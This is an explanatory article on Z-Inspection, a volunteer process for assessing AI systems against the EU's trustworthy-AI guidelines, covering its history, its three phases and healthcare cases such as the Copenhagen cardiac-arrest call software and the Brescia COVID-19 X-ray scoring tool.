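# Z-Inspection: a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy

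## The initiative, its founder and the EU guidelines it applies

In Z-Inspection, a team of volunteers from several disciplines examines one AI system in the setting where people use it, lists the ethical, technical and legal problems, and maps them to the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. A network led by the computer scientist Roberto V. Zicari has developed the process since about the end of 2018 and has applied it mainly to medical systems.

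An assessment has three phases (set-up, assess and resolve) and ends in recommendations to the use-case owner, the organisation or team responsible for the system. It is voluntary and not binding. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) present it as a way to complement legal compliance checks, not replace them. They develop and use the process, as do most of the people who have written about it, and there are few outside accounts.

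### The AI HLEG guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with applicable laws, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system that performs well in tests can still harm the people who work with it.

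The guidelines are not law. They rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which is roughly the demand that people can find out how a system works and why it produces a given output. From these the AI HLEG derived seven requirements for practice:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions when they use the system, and someone can supervise it.
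2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and resilient to attack, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and get explanations suited to them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and accessible to people with disabilities, and those affected have a say throughout its life.
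6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on the environment and on society.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

The AI HLEG divided each requirement into parts. Accountability, for instance, covers auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs and redress. The requirements apply to the staff, company, infrastructure and existing rules around an AI system as well as to its software. Zicari's group once proposed two more requirements, one on respect for the values of "Western Modern democracy" and one on avoiding concentrations of power. The slides from a talk Zicari gave in December 2024 show the original seven as the working list.

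Lawfulness gets the least attention of the three parts of trustworthy AI. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), an account of applying the process to a diabetes prediction tool in Korea, acknowledges that neither the guidelines nor Z-Inspection deals with it in detail.

The guidelines came with a list of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the list, and the AI HLEG presented the revised version on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI is available as a document and a web tool. Developers and organisations that deploy AI use it to assess their own systems.

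### What Zicari's group found lacking

Nearly a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines existed when Vetter and colleagues wrote. They chose the AI HLEG's because they considered its principles and requirements specific enough to organise an assessment around, unlike many of the others. Their main criticism is that the AI HLEG wrote the requirements for AI in general and did not specify how the meaning of fairness or well-being would differ between, say, an emergency call centre and a nature reserve.

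The Z-Inspection group is more critical of ALTAI. It argues that ALTAI is a static checklist that takes no account of changes in the technology, and that nobody verifies developers' answers, such as a claim that a system is accurate. Many questions also don't suit the systems the group has assessed. A large part of the robustness section concerns cyber attacks, but the devices in the group's assessments had no internet connection. The accessibility questions assume a varied public, but most of the systems had a small number of specialist users. Some of the advice, such as matching the variety of preferences and abilities in society, gives developers little idea of what to do. The group still recommends ALTAI as a first pass to find the areas that need a closer look.

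Part of this criticism seems a little unfair. ALTAI was designed as a self-assessment, and in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* the High-Level Expert Group on AI invites organisations to pick out the elements that fit their system and sector and to add their own, so they can skip questions that don't apply. The point about verification is harder to answer, because only the developer fills in the form and no second party can ask for evidence. Z-Inspection involves a second party who can ask for it.

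However, ALTAI's faults cannot have prompted the project, because the final list came out only as the group was finishing its first assessment. At the time, one member, the philosopher James Brusseau, expected the list to be a good resource for the future.

### Frankfurt, 2018 to 2020

The project began among computer scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt. According to Vetter and colleagues, the researchers tried to assess a real AI system with the EU guidelines. They could judge its technical properties but were not equipped to judge the properties that mattered to its field of use. They also could not reliably recognise ethical dilemmas or work out the implications of the problems they found. They therefore approached ethicists and specialists in the field, and then developed a procedure for gathering information, briefing newcomers and identifying ethical issues.

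The initiative's own statements differ slightly on when the work began. Zicari's slides date the start of the research to January 2019. *Z-Inspection®* (2021), by Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues, was the first paper to set out the full process. Its announcement mentions two and a half years of work up to March 2021, which suggests a start in autumn 2018. Either way, work began before the AI HLEG had finished its guidelines.

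Two early posts on a European Commission forum show how the team grew. In September 2019 Zicari (2019), in *Z-inspection*, shared a talk he had just given at Google's headquarters in California and invited outsiders to join. He credited five contributors, all from the Frankfurt Big Data Lab. A later post, the Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection*, lists eleven people. The newcomers included an applied ethicist from Aalborg University and two researchers attached to the Charité hospital in Berlin, one of them in its cardiology department. By March 2021 the paper on the process had seventeen authors.

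The second post also set rules on conflicts of interest. An inspection could not go ahead if the inspectors had ties to the organisation being examined, or if nobody had assessed the inspectors' potential bias. Ties to the makers of assessment tools were less serious and only restricted which tools the team could use.

Zicari was then professor of database and information systems at Goethe University, where he had founded the Frankfurt Big Data Lab. The notice for an October 2020 talk, Zicari's *Z-Inspection* (2020), gives that affiliation. He has since left the post, according to Seoul National University's *Roberto V. Zicari*, which describes him as an affiliated professor at Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Helsinki and an adjunct professor at the Seoul university's Graduate School of Data Science. He also edits ODBMS.org, a web portal that publishes notices for the initiative.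 In June 2026 it still carried the group's earlier report on its methods, Zicari, Amann, Bruneault and colleagues' *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (2022).

### The heart device

The first system the group assessed predicts a person's risk of heart disease. Brusseau (2020), who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, says only in *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* that the device came from a German company and was already in use. An earlier forum post by the Frankfurt lab links to the website of the company Cardisio as its cardiology case. According to Cardisio's *Our AI-based Technology*, the test records the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions for about four minutes, then software in the cloud analyses the recording and returns a report with a risk score.

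According to Zicari's slides, the assessment ran from January 2019 to August 2020. The company had invited the assessment but had no member on the team. The team included philosophers, AI engineers and physicians, who met online in meetings of eight to twelve people. Most participants were northern Europeans, many of them from Frankfurt. Brusseau, who teaches philosophy at Pace University in New York, drew nine lessons from the work, several of which concern time the team wasted.

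The team's most serious mistake was changing ethical principles midway. A cheap and convenient heart test will lead more people to ask for further tests, which cost public money that could have gone to schools or parks. The team first discussed this under beneficence, the duty to do good. It then adopted a set of principles without beneficence and had to rebuild the discussion under justice, and later it switched again. It settled on the EU's AI HLEG guidelines because they had official backing and because their principle of preventing harm fits well with medical ethics. Vetter and colleagues describe a project that set out to apply the EU guidelines, whereas in Brusseau's account the team chose them after several rounds of trial and error. Both accounts could be true if the researchers began with the EU text and then tried others, but Brusseau was recording events close to the time.

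Handling the device mattered more than reading about it. The device showed its result as either green or red, and seeing the colours led the assessors to ask how a patient would interpret them. They wondered whether green means that diet no longer matters, how much risk red stands for, and whether some people would live better without knowing. The company added an intermediate yellow. Brusseau does not say that the assessment prompted the change, and doubts that a third colour resolves these questions.

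The team's physicians started from medical practice and raised the problem of false positives. A test that catches nearly everyone with heart disease may also alarm many healthy people and send them for needless examinations. Its philosophers started from the guidelines, where the idea of solidarity, that nobody should be left behind, led them to ask who was in the training data. The data came from a limited geographical area, and gender and race were not always labelled, so the device might work less well for some groups than for others. Under a strict reading of solidarity, people the data covered well would have to wait until the company had checked the device on everyone else. A looser reading would allow use to begin while the company gathered the missing data.

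The discussion still did not end, and at one stage Brusseau feared it never would. The team solved this with a short format for recording problems. Each member described each problem in a few words, chose the principle, requirement and sub-requirement that fitted best, and named any tension, meaning a conflict between two values in the use of the system. In one entry, Brusseau wrote that the algorithm's opacity makes it unclear who is accountable for a diagnosis. Brusseau classified this under the principle of fairness, the requirement of accountability and the sub-requirement of auditability, and named the tension as accuracy versus transparency. Because all the answers had the same format, the team could compare them and agree quickly. Brusseau admits that the format lost some nuance but thinks the team would otherwise have reached no conclusion.

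The article is an opinion piece by a participant, with no figures on the device's accuracy and no evidence that patients fared better after the assessment. Brusseau acknowledges that manufacturers would fix many of the problems anyway for commercial reasons, and sees the value of an ethics evaluation in the questions it makes a company face. This claim is modest and plausible, but it leaves no obvious way to tell a successful assessment from an unsuccessful one.

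### The network

Zicari's slides call the initiative a "non-organized organization". Its members take part in assessments either as part of their research or in their free time. Vetter and colleagues state that participants are not paid for an assessment, and that neither they nor the initiative take money from the use-case owner. This removes the most obvious reason to assess a system leniently, but it also makes the work depend on the time academics and volunteers can spare. The rule still allows other sponsors. According to Seoul National University's *Third World Z-inspection® Conference* (2025), the company Merck supported the network's meeting of more than fifty experts in Seoul in May 2025.

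Z-Inspection is a registered trademark. Under a Creative Commons licence, anyone may copy and adapt the material on the process for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the source and release their versions on the same terms. According to the early forum posts, the team also wanted to establish a brand, "Z Inspected".

The initiative has grown mostly through affiliated laboratories, usually university groups that take the name "Trustworthy AI Lab". The University of Innsbruck's *Departement of Theory and Future of Law open a Trustworthy AI Lab* lists 26 labs, 12 other institutions and 3 research projects, probably as of mid-2024. Thirty of the 38 labs and institutions were in Europe, and the rest were in cities such as Chicago, Ibadan, Pune and Kyoto. The 38 included two hospital-based groups, in Gliwice and Berlin, and an IT unit of the Dutch interior ministry. In December 2024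 Zicari counted 28 labs and 18 institutions. Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an undated and apparently later article on a European Commission portal, reports more than 80 labs and institutions and over 100 individual experts across 40 countries. The article draws on an interview with Zicari, so the figures may well be the initiative's own.

Joining Z-Inspection as an affiliate seems to require little. OsloMet's *NordSTAR is affiliated with Z-Inspection* describes the Norwegian university's AI centre as adopting the process for real AI systems, and lists no conditions. A group at a technical university in Athens only "aims to adopt" it, according to the Information Management Unit's *Affiliation to Z-Inspection® for Trustworthy AI* (2024). The lab at Østfold University College in Norway plans to work on cases with other labs, apply for grants and exchange teachers. CERTAIN,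 a group concerned with guarantees and certification in AI, expects to gain assessment methods and contacts. The number of affiliates is therefore a poor guide to how often assessments take place. In September 2023 Vetter and colleagues listed five assessments, four in healthcare and one of a Dutch system that monitors heathland from satellite images.

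## How an assessment works, step by step

The team that examined the heart device worked out much of its method along the way. In 2021 Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues turned that experience into a fixed sequence, which they described as the first process, to their knowledge, for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. The group has since revised it in *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* and in the shorter version that Vetter and colleagues published a year later. The revisions came from the group's reviews of its own assessments, interviews with outside stakeholders and suggestions from participants, so the evidence for them is mostly the experience of people who took part.

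### Setting up

Before any analysis, the team and the use-case owner establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether the work will leave out any important stakeholder, and whether someone will repeat it later, perhaps with different people. They check that the assessment is legally admissible. They also agree on how to treat the owner's intellectual property, which can mean nondisclosure agreements or limits on what the team may publish.

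The next step is to address conflicts of interest. The Frankfurt Big Data Lab's early rules barred people with ties to the organisation from carrying out an inspection. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021), the group's later report on a Copenhagen system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, describes a milder response to conflicts that emerge during an inspection. The team records the conflict and tells whoever requested the work.

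After assessing a product already on sale, the group decided that an outside company that built a system may not join the team assessing it. The use-case owner must declare that it has no compromising ties to this vendor, and in some cases all communication with the vendor goes through the owner. Excluding vendors keeps out a party with a commercial interest, but it also keeps out the engineers who know the software best. In Copenhagen the model was proprietary, and the assessors never learned the details of its implementation. They could confirm the owner's trial results from an anonymised dataset, but could not rebuild the model and test it themselves. Use-case owners, however, belong to the team even when they developed the system.

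Vetter and colleagues list eight roles:

- a team lead
- a rapporteur, who takes minutes and organises documents
- experts in the field of use
- technical experts
- legal experts
- ethicists
- representatives of end users
- representatives of the people the system affects

Z-Inspection recommends including several experts from the same field. A general physician and a dermatologist may want different things from the same tool, and clinicians who treat different populations notice different gaps. It advises against adding people late because this can upset the balance of views, although a team sometimes discovers only midway that it lacks expertise it needs.

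The recommended team size is 10 to 20 people. A smaller team is likely to lack expertise in a relevant field, and a larger one loses time to communication. Some of the group's own assessments have used more people. About 30 took part in Copenhagen, and more than 40 helped assess a system in Brescia, Italy, that scores lung damage on the chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

The guidance on including patients is less clear. Vetter and colleagues' model team has 15 members, none from the affected population, yet they later give affected people one of its four working groups. They also write that patient representatives filled this role in their healthcare assessments, but then say that future healthcare assessments would benefit from including them. Patients did have representatives in Copenhagen and Brescia, so the practice may be better than the written advice.

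Finally, the team decides what to examine. It looks at the AI system together with its "ecosystem", which Zicari and colleagues define as the sectors of society and the stakeholders among which the AI plays a role, in their political and economic context. Taken literally, this definition sets no limit, so the team has to write down where its examination will stop. Vetter and colleagues advise setting the boundary as wide as is feasible. They found owners willing to look beyond narrow compliance, partly because the result does not bind them. The choice of boundary can change the assessment considerably. In Brescia, the team included the pandemic, so Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*, suggest comparing the system with exhausted rather than rested radiologists.

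### Scenarios and claims

The assess phase begins with socio-technical scenarios. In workshops, the use-case owner presents the system and the team asks questions. Someone writes a summary from a template, and team members add questions to it. The finished scenario covers the system's aim, technology and setting, the people and organisations around it, and what each of them expects.

Zicari and colleagues sort the actors into three classes. Primary actors are in direct contact with the system, secondary actors develop or install it without using it, and tertiary actors belong to the wider setting. In the Copenhagen scenario, callers need instructions they can follow, dispatchers need correct information, and the vendor wants profit and a good reputation. If the patient dies, relatives may look for someone to hold responsible, which raises a problem of accountability before anyone has examined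 the software.

One system can have several scenarios. The Brescia team considered the system's current use in one hospital, a possible website for places with few radiologists, and the scoring of large archives of old images. A fault that matters little when a radiologist checks every score could matter much more where no radiologist is available.

Most of the information comes from the owner, and Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the narrative about how people would use a system and how it would affect them. To counter this, they separate what the owner says from what the team says and ask the owner for verifiable claims, meaning precise statements supported by evidence. The team also asks for definitions, so an owner who calls a system fair has to explain what fairness means in that case. Terms that have different meanings in medicine and computer science need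 to be clarified early.

The group organises the claims using the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method, which comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems. For example, an owner might claim that a tool helps radiologists. This is too broad to check, so the owner would break it into narrower claims: that the tool's scores agree with those of experienced radiologists, and that radiologists make fewer mistakes when they see the scores. Each claim needs its own evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A study of the tool's accuracy would support the first claim but not the second.

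Experts sometimes disagree about the evidence, and peer-reviewed studies may support both sides. The group then records both views. In the assessment of a skin lesion tool, such a disagreement led the owners to rethink the tool's main goal.

Checking the claims is probably the weakest part of the phase in practice. The phase has four tasks (scenarios, issues, mapping and verification), which the team may go through several times. The Copenhagen paper covers the first three and leaves verification for a later publication. Vetter and colleagues also acknowledge that they had too few qualified volunteers to do code reviews, security reviews or red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Brescia model and its training data are public, so secrecy was not always the obstacle. Without such tests, a team can say whether a developer's evidence is convincing but may not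 find a fault that the developer missed.

### From open to closed vocabulary

In early assessments, a mixed sub-team described the issues. As teams grew, they found it better to form working groups of people with a shared background, such as radiologists, machine learning experts or social scientists. Each group studies the scenarios and drafts a report independently. All the groups then read and comment on the drafts before each writes its final version. This lets specialists talk efficiently among themselves and makes an early opinion less likely to sway the whole team.

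The groups look for different things. Experts in the field where the system is used ask whether the developers stated the problem well and whether the outputs resemble an expert's decisions. Technical experts examine the size and diversity of the datasets and whether the evaluation was sound. Lawyers look at privacy, data protection and decision-making, and people affected by the system raise their own concerns. Vetter and colleagues regret that past teams had no specialists in human behaviour or interface design, although several issues those teams found concerned how people interact with AI.

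Many of these experts have no training in ethics. To help them, the team hands out a catalogue of tensions that Jess Whittlestone and colleagues compiled for the Nuffield Foundation in 2019:

- accuracy versus fairness
- accuracy versus explainability
- privacy versus transparency
- quality of services versus privacy
- personalisation versus solidarity
- convenience versus dignity
- efficiency versus safety and sustainability
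- satisfaction of preferences versus equality

Whittlestone and colleagues also suggest looking for other tensions by comparing a system's effects on winners and losers, in the short and long term, and locally and globally. For example, a system might benefit one region now but harm the wider population later.

Up to this point, the experts describe issues in their own words (the "open vocabulary"). In the mapping step, they translate each issue into the "closed vocabulary" of the four principles and seven requirements. This helps a radiologist or engineer explain why a technical fault is also an ethical problem.

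One issue from Brescia has the title "low system transparency". The software consists of several neural networks in sequence, and its complexity makes it hard to connect the X-ray that goes in with the severity score that comes out. The assessors mapped the issue to three principles, each with one requirement. Vetter and colleagues reproduce the result without giving reasons, but plausible ones are easy to supply:

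- **Respect for human autonomy, human agency and oversight:** a radiologist who cannot see where a score comes from has little to go on when deciding whether to overrule it.
- **Prevention of harm, technical robustness and safety:** errors are harder to find in a long chain of networks, and a wrong score could affect a patient's care.
- **Explicability, transparency:** the system does not give its users an adequate account of its output.

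In the heart assessment, Brusseau's format went one level further, to the sub-requirements. The group has since settled on the seven requirements, because the four principles proved too coarse and the sub-requirements offered so many options that it was hard to choose among them. The Brescia mapping did not use the two extra requirements that the 2021 paper proposed.

A team could replace the EU list with another set of principles, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's, and keep the other steps. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* describes an assessment in Korea in which the team kept the EU list and added a human rights assessment. Vetter and colleagues accept that this flexibility has a philosophical drawback. The process does not choose between rival theories of justice, such as whether fair outcomes or fair procedures matter more, so a team can apply a definition of fairness but gets no help choosing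 one.

### Does it matter who does the mapping?

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping of an issue depends strongly on the background of the person doing it. They consider this a strength, because experts from different fields bring out different sides of a problem.

The reply seems right about finding issues. A lawyer and an engineer will notice different faults, so a team that wants a full list needs both. Mapping one issue to several requirements, as in the Brescia example, also makes sense. The reply is much less convincing about the labels. If one group files a problem under transparency and another files it under accountability, the difference may reflect the groups more than the system. Readers could not then safely count the issues under each requirement, or compare two systems that different teams had assessed.

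The group's experience supports the objection. In Brescia the mappers, a working group drawn from all the others, tried to merge the lists by sorting issues according to requirement. Allahabadi and colleagues say they consolidated the results this way, and note that it showed how perspectives differ. Vetter and colleagues recall that it did not work well, because different groups had assigned similar issues to "vastly different key requirements". They report no measure of how often mappers agree. Two teams could measure this fairly easily by mapping the same list of issues separately and comparing the results.

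The damage is probably limited, though, because the advice an owner receives depends mainly on the issue and the kind of tension behind it. A recommendation can therefore be sensible even if the label is questionable. A more serious risk, which Vetter and colleagues also admit, is that a team with gaps in its knowledge or a shared bias wrongly dismisses a problem. Consensus does not protect against this when everyone has the same gap.

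### Merging the lists

The mappers consolidate the working groups' lists of issues into one, which they can do by hand when there are fewer than about ten issues. In Brescia there were over 50, too many for any one person to keep in mind. The mappers therefore had no first draft to discuss, which made agreement even harder. The groups also used different terms for similar problems.

Vetter, Tithi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Sentence Embeddings and Semantic Similarity for Seeking Consensus*, built a language-processing tool to help experts seek consensus. Their data were 58 issues from 51 experts in six working groups. The 21 technical experts contributed 23 issues, and the three ethicists in the ethics group contributed four.

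The tool first converts the title and description of each issue into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. A neural network trained on more than a billion pairs of sentences does the conversion. The tool then compares two issues, with embeddings a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 suggests that the two texts have similar meanings. The researchers tried two ways of grouping the issues using these embeddings. The first compresses each embedding's 768 numbers to two, plots each issue as a point on a map, and looks for clusters. It produced 12 groups, most with three to five issues. The second links each issue to the one most similar to it and treats every connected set as a group. It produced 11 groups and also ranked the issues within each group, and the top one often served as a summary.

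Both methods grouped a technical expert's concern that the training data were unrepresentative with an ethicist's concern that nobody could tell whether the system treated demographic groups differently. Mappers easily miss this kind of overlap in a long list. But the tool also made mistakes because it gave single words too much weight. It grouped a suggestion that wider access would improve transparency with a worry that too many people had access. It also grouped all the issues containing the word "Score", and people later had to move some of them.

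The mappers used only the second method, for a first sorting, then discussed the groups and reached a consensus. Participants found that the sorting made the discussion easier. The researchers judged the quality of the groups by reading them, and had data from only one assessment. Vetter and colleagues include the tool in their account of the process, although they say elsewhere that they list only changes they could verify as useful in at least one other assessment. A team of the recommended size may not need it.

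### Recommendations

In the resolve phase, the team decides what to advise. Some recommendations come directly from discussion. In Brescia, the ethicists weighed the usual procedures for informed consent against the need to train an algorithm quickly in a pandemic, and recommended a policy to protect patients' rights in such emergencies. The team classifies tensions by consensus, using three classes from Whittlestone and colleagues.

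| Class | Source of the conflict | Recommendation to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| True dilemma | The task itself, so any system would face it | Acknowledge the conflict, and state openly which trade-off you chose and why |
| Dilemma in practice | The system's present features | Improve the system, for example with more data, more validation or better ways for users to give feedback |
| False dilemma | None, because a known option satisfies both values | Adopt that option |

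Suppose a diagnostic tool is less accurate for a minority group, and correcting this would lower its overall accuracy. If the cause is too little data from that group, the team has a dilemma in practice and can recommend collecting more data. If a better method already exists that serves everyone equally well, the dilemma is false. It is a true dilemma only if no possible data or method would help, and the owner then has to choose and defend the choice.

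A true dilemma requires the least of the owner, who has to explain the trade-off but not remove it. An owner who wants to avoid expensive changes therefore has a reason to argue that a problem is unavoidable, and a team without the right technical experts may find this hard to dispute. A team might also make the opposite mistake and send developers to look for a fix that doesn't exist.

Owners can ignore the recommendations, or withhold information earlier to avoid a bad result. Vetter and colleagues write that getting owners to act on recommendations is an open research problem.

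### Ethical maintenance

An assessment describes a system at one point in time. Developers may later retrain the model or update its software, and users may rely on the system in ways its engineers did not expect. New medical knowledge can also change what counts as a correct answer. In Brescia, the makers of the X-ray machines often update the machines' software, and the hospital has no control over this. The technical experts warned that an update could undermine the model's predictions.

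The group proposes "ethical maintenance", the continued monitoring of a system after its release. Düdder, Möslein and colleagues (2021) present a process model for it in *Ethical maintenance of artificial intelligence systems*. They adapted the model from Reliability-Centered Maintenance, a method engineers use to plan the upkeep of equipment around the ways it can fail. One immediate benefit is an up-to-date record of the system's past and present states, which also helps whoever eventually replaces it.

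The resolve phase includes ethical maintenance only "when required", and the Brescia team postponed it to a second stage. Volunteers would find it hard to continue this work for years. Vetter and colleagues compare their role to that of scientific peer reviewers and consider the process less suited to continuous auditing, so in practice the system's owner has to do most of the monitoring.

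## Three healthcare assessments and what they found

The Z-Inspection group has published detailed accounts of three medical assessments. It examined software already in routine use in Copenhagen, worked on an early prototype at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and assessed a system that one hospital in Brescia was trying out.

### Copenhagen: software for emergency calls

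Copenhagen's emergency medical service failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call. Callers in these cases received no instructions for chest compressions, and a patient's chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Cardiac arrests make up about 1% of calls, so each of the 65 or so dispatchers deals with 10 to 20 a year.

A research team at the service, led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, commissioned a start-up to build software that could help. The software converts the conversation into text, and a classifier estimates from the words how likely an arrest is. If the caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, for example, the estimate crosses a threshold and an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The developers made the software disregard background noise because an earlier version confused gasping breaths,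 a strong sign of cardiac arrest, with passing buses and scraping chairs.

The team first tested the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. Zicari and colleagues report that the software took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. However, only 20.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions. That is about four false alerts for every true one, compared with two for the dispatchers. Blomberg's team deliberately accepted more false alerts because it considered a missed arrest much more harmful than a false alarm.

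Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested the software on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers checked the calls against the national cardiac arrest register and analysed 654 confirmed arrests.

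| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = 0.15 for recognition). The software itself performed about as well as it had on the recordings. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

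Most of the false alerts occur because arrests are rare. Of every 1,000 calls, between six and seven concern an arrest, and the software detects five or six of them. It also wrongly flags about 26 of the other calls (2.6%). As a result, only 17.8% of its alerts in the trial were correct. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Whether this would save lives overall depends on how much it would delay help for other patients, which the trial did not measure.

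Researchers have offered different explanations for why the alerts made so little difference. Blomberg and colleagues think dispatchers did not comply with them and should have had more training. Zicari's team suspected a lack of trust, or fatigue from so many false alarms. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022), a plan for studying a similar tool in Wales, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers were already too good to improve much.

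The trial's design supports this last explanation. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and in those calls dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without help. The researchers had based their sample size on an expected difference of 10 percentage points, but recognition could have risen by at most 9.5. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit. Neither study measured survival, and Blomberg's team told the assessors that doing so would take several centres or about eight years.

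The service put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared. Zicari and colleagues conclude from this that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before deployment.

### Ten issues and nine tensions

Four working groups produced a consolidated list of ten issues in Copenhagen.

| Issue | Requirement |
|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the software should advise dispatchers or control them | Human agency and oversight |
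| It is unclear how well the service protects callers' data and who has access | Privacy and data governance |
| Dispatchers consented to the trial, but patients did not | Human agency and oversight |
| The training data may cover too few languages, accents and voices | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| False alerts could harm patients and tie up ambulances | Technical robustness and safety |
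| Dispatchers cannot see why an alert appeared | Transparency |
| The software may be vulnerable to cyber attacks | Technical robustness and safety |
| The benefit of the software is unclear | Societal and environmental well-being |
| The trials lacked a diverse group of patients and dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| It is unclear whether the software is a medical device and whether the authorities checked its safety sufficiently | Technical robustness and safety |

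Two of these, the false alerts and the unclear benefit, largely repeat what the trial had found. The assessment adds more on consent, regulation and fairness. The regional ethics committee had waived ethical approval for the trial, and the software had no European certification as a medical device. In a workshop, the assessors learned that the software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Some dispatchers speak English or German, but the developers had trained the software only on Danish. These callers still reach a human dispatcher, so the main danger is that dispatchers might come to feel reassured when the software gives no alert.

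None of the ten issues in the consolidated list comes under accountability, although the assessors discuss liability at length. They point out that an injured person would struggle to prove that proprietary software was defective, and that a dispatcher might have to justify ignoring a correct alert.

The report also contradicts itself about whether dispatchers helped design the system. According to one passage, Blomberg's team consulted them in several workshops and they helped design the alert. The assessors wonder whether the alert was ineffective because dispatchers had shaped it. Under the first issue, however, they write that dispatchers "were not involved in the system design". Both statements could be true if the second refers only to the underlying model, but the report does not make this distinction.

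The assessors classed eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, which any system with this task would face:

- autonomy versus accuracy
- privacy versus accuracy
- fairness versus accuracy
- safety versus efficiency
- accuracy versus explainability
- security versus accessibility
- utility versus economic interests
- safety versus convenience

The remaining tension, autonomy versus quality of services, concerns consent from callers and patients. The assessors classed it as a dilemma in practice.

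Safety versus efficiency looks like a true dilemma, because cardiac arrests are so rare that any imperfect detector has to trade missed cases against false alarms. Fairness versus accuracy does not seem to belong on the list. The assessors attribute the unfairness to ethnic and gender bias in this particular system's training data, and they recommend training on more representative data or warning dispatchers when a call is unlike the training data. Better data could improve accuracy for minorities without reducing it for anyone else, so this is a dilemma in practice by the group's definition.

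It may still be hard to solve. Sujan and colleagues expect that Wales may have too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train a system well. But a shortage of data in one language is not a conflict that every system would face.

The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is also doubtful. The assessors recommend a method that calculates explanations separately, without changing the model or its accuracy. They also recommend involving potential patients and callers, studying how the dispatchers' questions affect the software's output, and asking the Danish authorities about certification.

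### Would explanations help the dispatchers?

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), including two of Copenhagen's researchers, followed up on the unexplained alerts in *To explain or not to explain?*. They compare developing the software further with and without explanations. Only excellent results in clinical trials could justify relying on software that does not explain its alerts. If explanations were added, the screen could highlight the words that triggered an alert, so a dispatcher might notice a remark that had seemed unimportant earlier in the call.

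Their main argument is that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, with no information for choosing between the two. Whether the software explains its alerts would therefore determine whether it supports the decision, as its designers intended, or drives it.

This seems overstated. Amann and colleagues themselves write that, under the protocol, dispatchers should respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answers are better evidence of a cardiac arrest than a list of the words that triggered the alert would be.

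Amann and colleagues also acknowledge serious problems with explanations. In some experiments, explanations made it harder for users to notice a model's mistakes, and the usual methods of explanation only approximate what a complex model does. Dispatchers would also have very little time to read them. Amann and colleagues conclude that the need for explanations depends on the system, and they oppose a general legal requirement. The Copenhagen trial did not test explanations, so the idea that they would have changed how dispatchers responded remains a hypothesis.

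The explainability paper is an argument based on workshops and earlier research, not the verification Zicari and colleagues had promised. According to the paper, the software was still in use in early 2022.

The Welsh study is about a tool from the Danish company Corti. Corti is probably also the Copenhagen vendor, because Zicari and colleagues cite research by a Corti employee as the vendor's work. With Corti's cooperation, Sujan and colleagues planned to analyse hazards, inspect the model and test it in a simulated setting. The Copenhagen assessors did not have this access.

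### The skin lesion prototype

Neural networks can identify melanoma in magnified skin images, in some tests better than trained dermatologists, but their output comes without an explanation. A DFKI team led by Andreas Dengel built an add-on called exAID to provide one. It measures how much a network's output reflects features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks, irregular dots or a blue-white veil. It then writes a short explanation and marks the features on the image.

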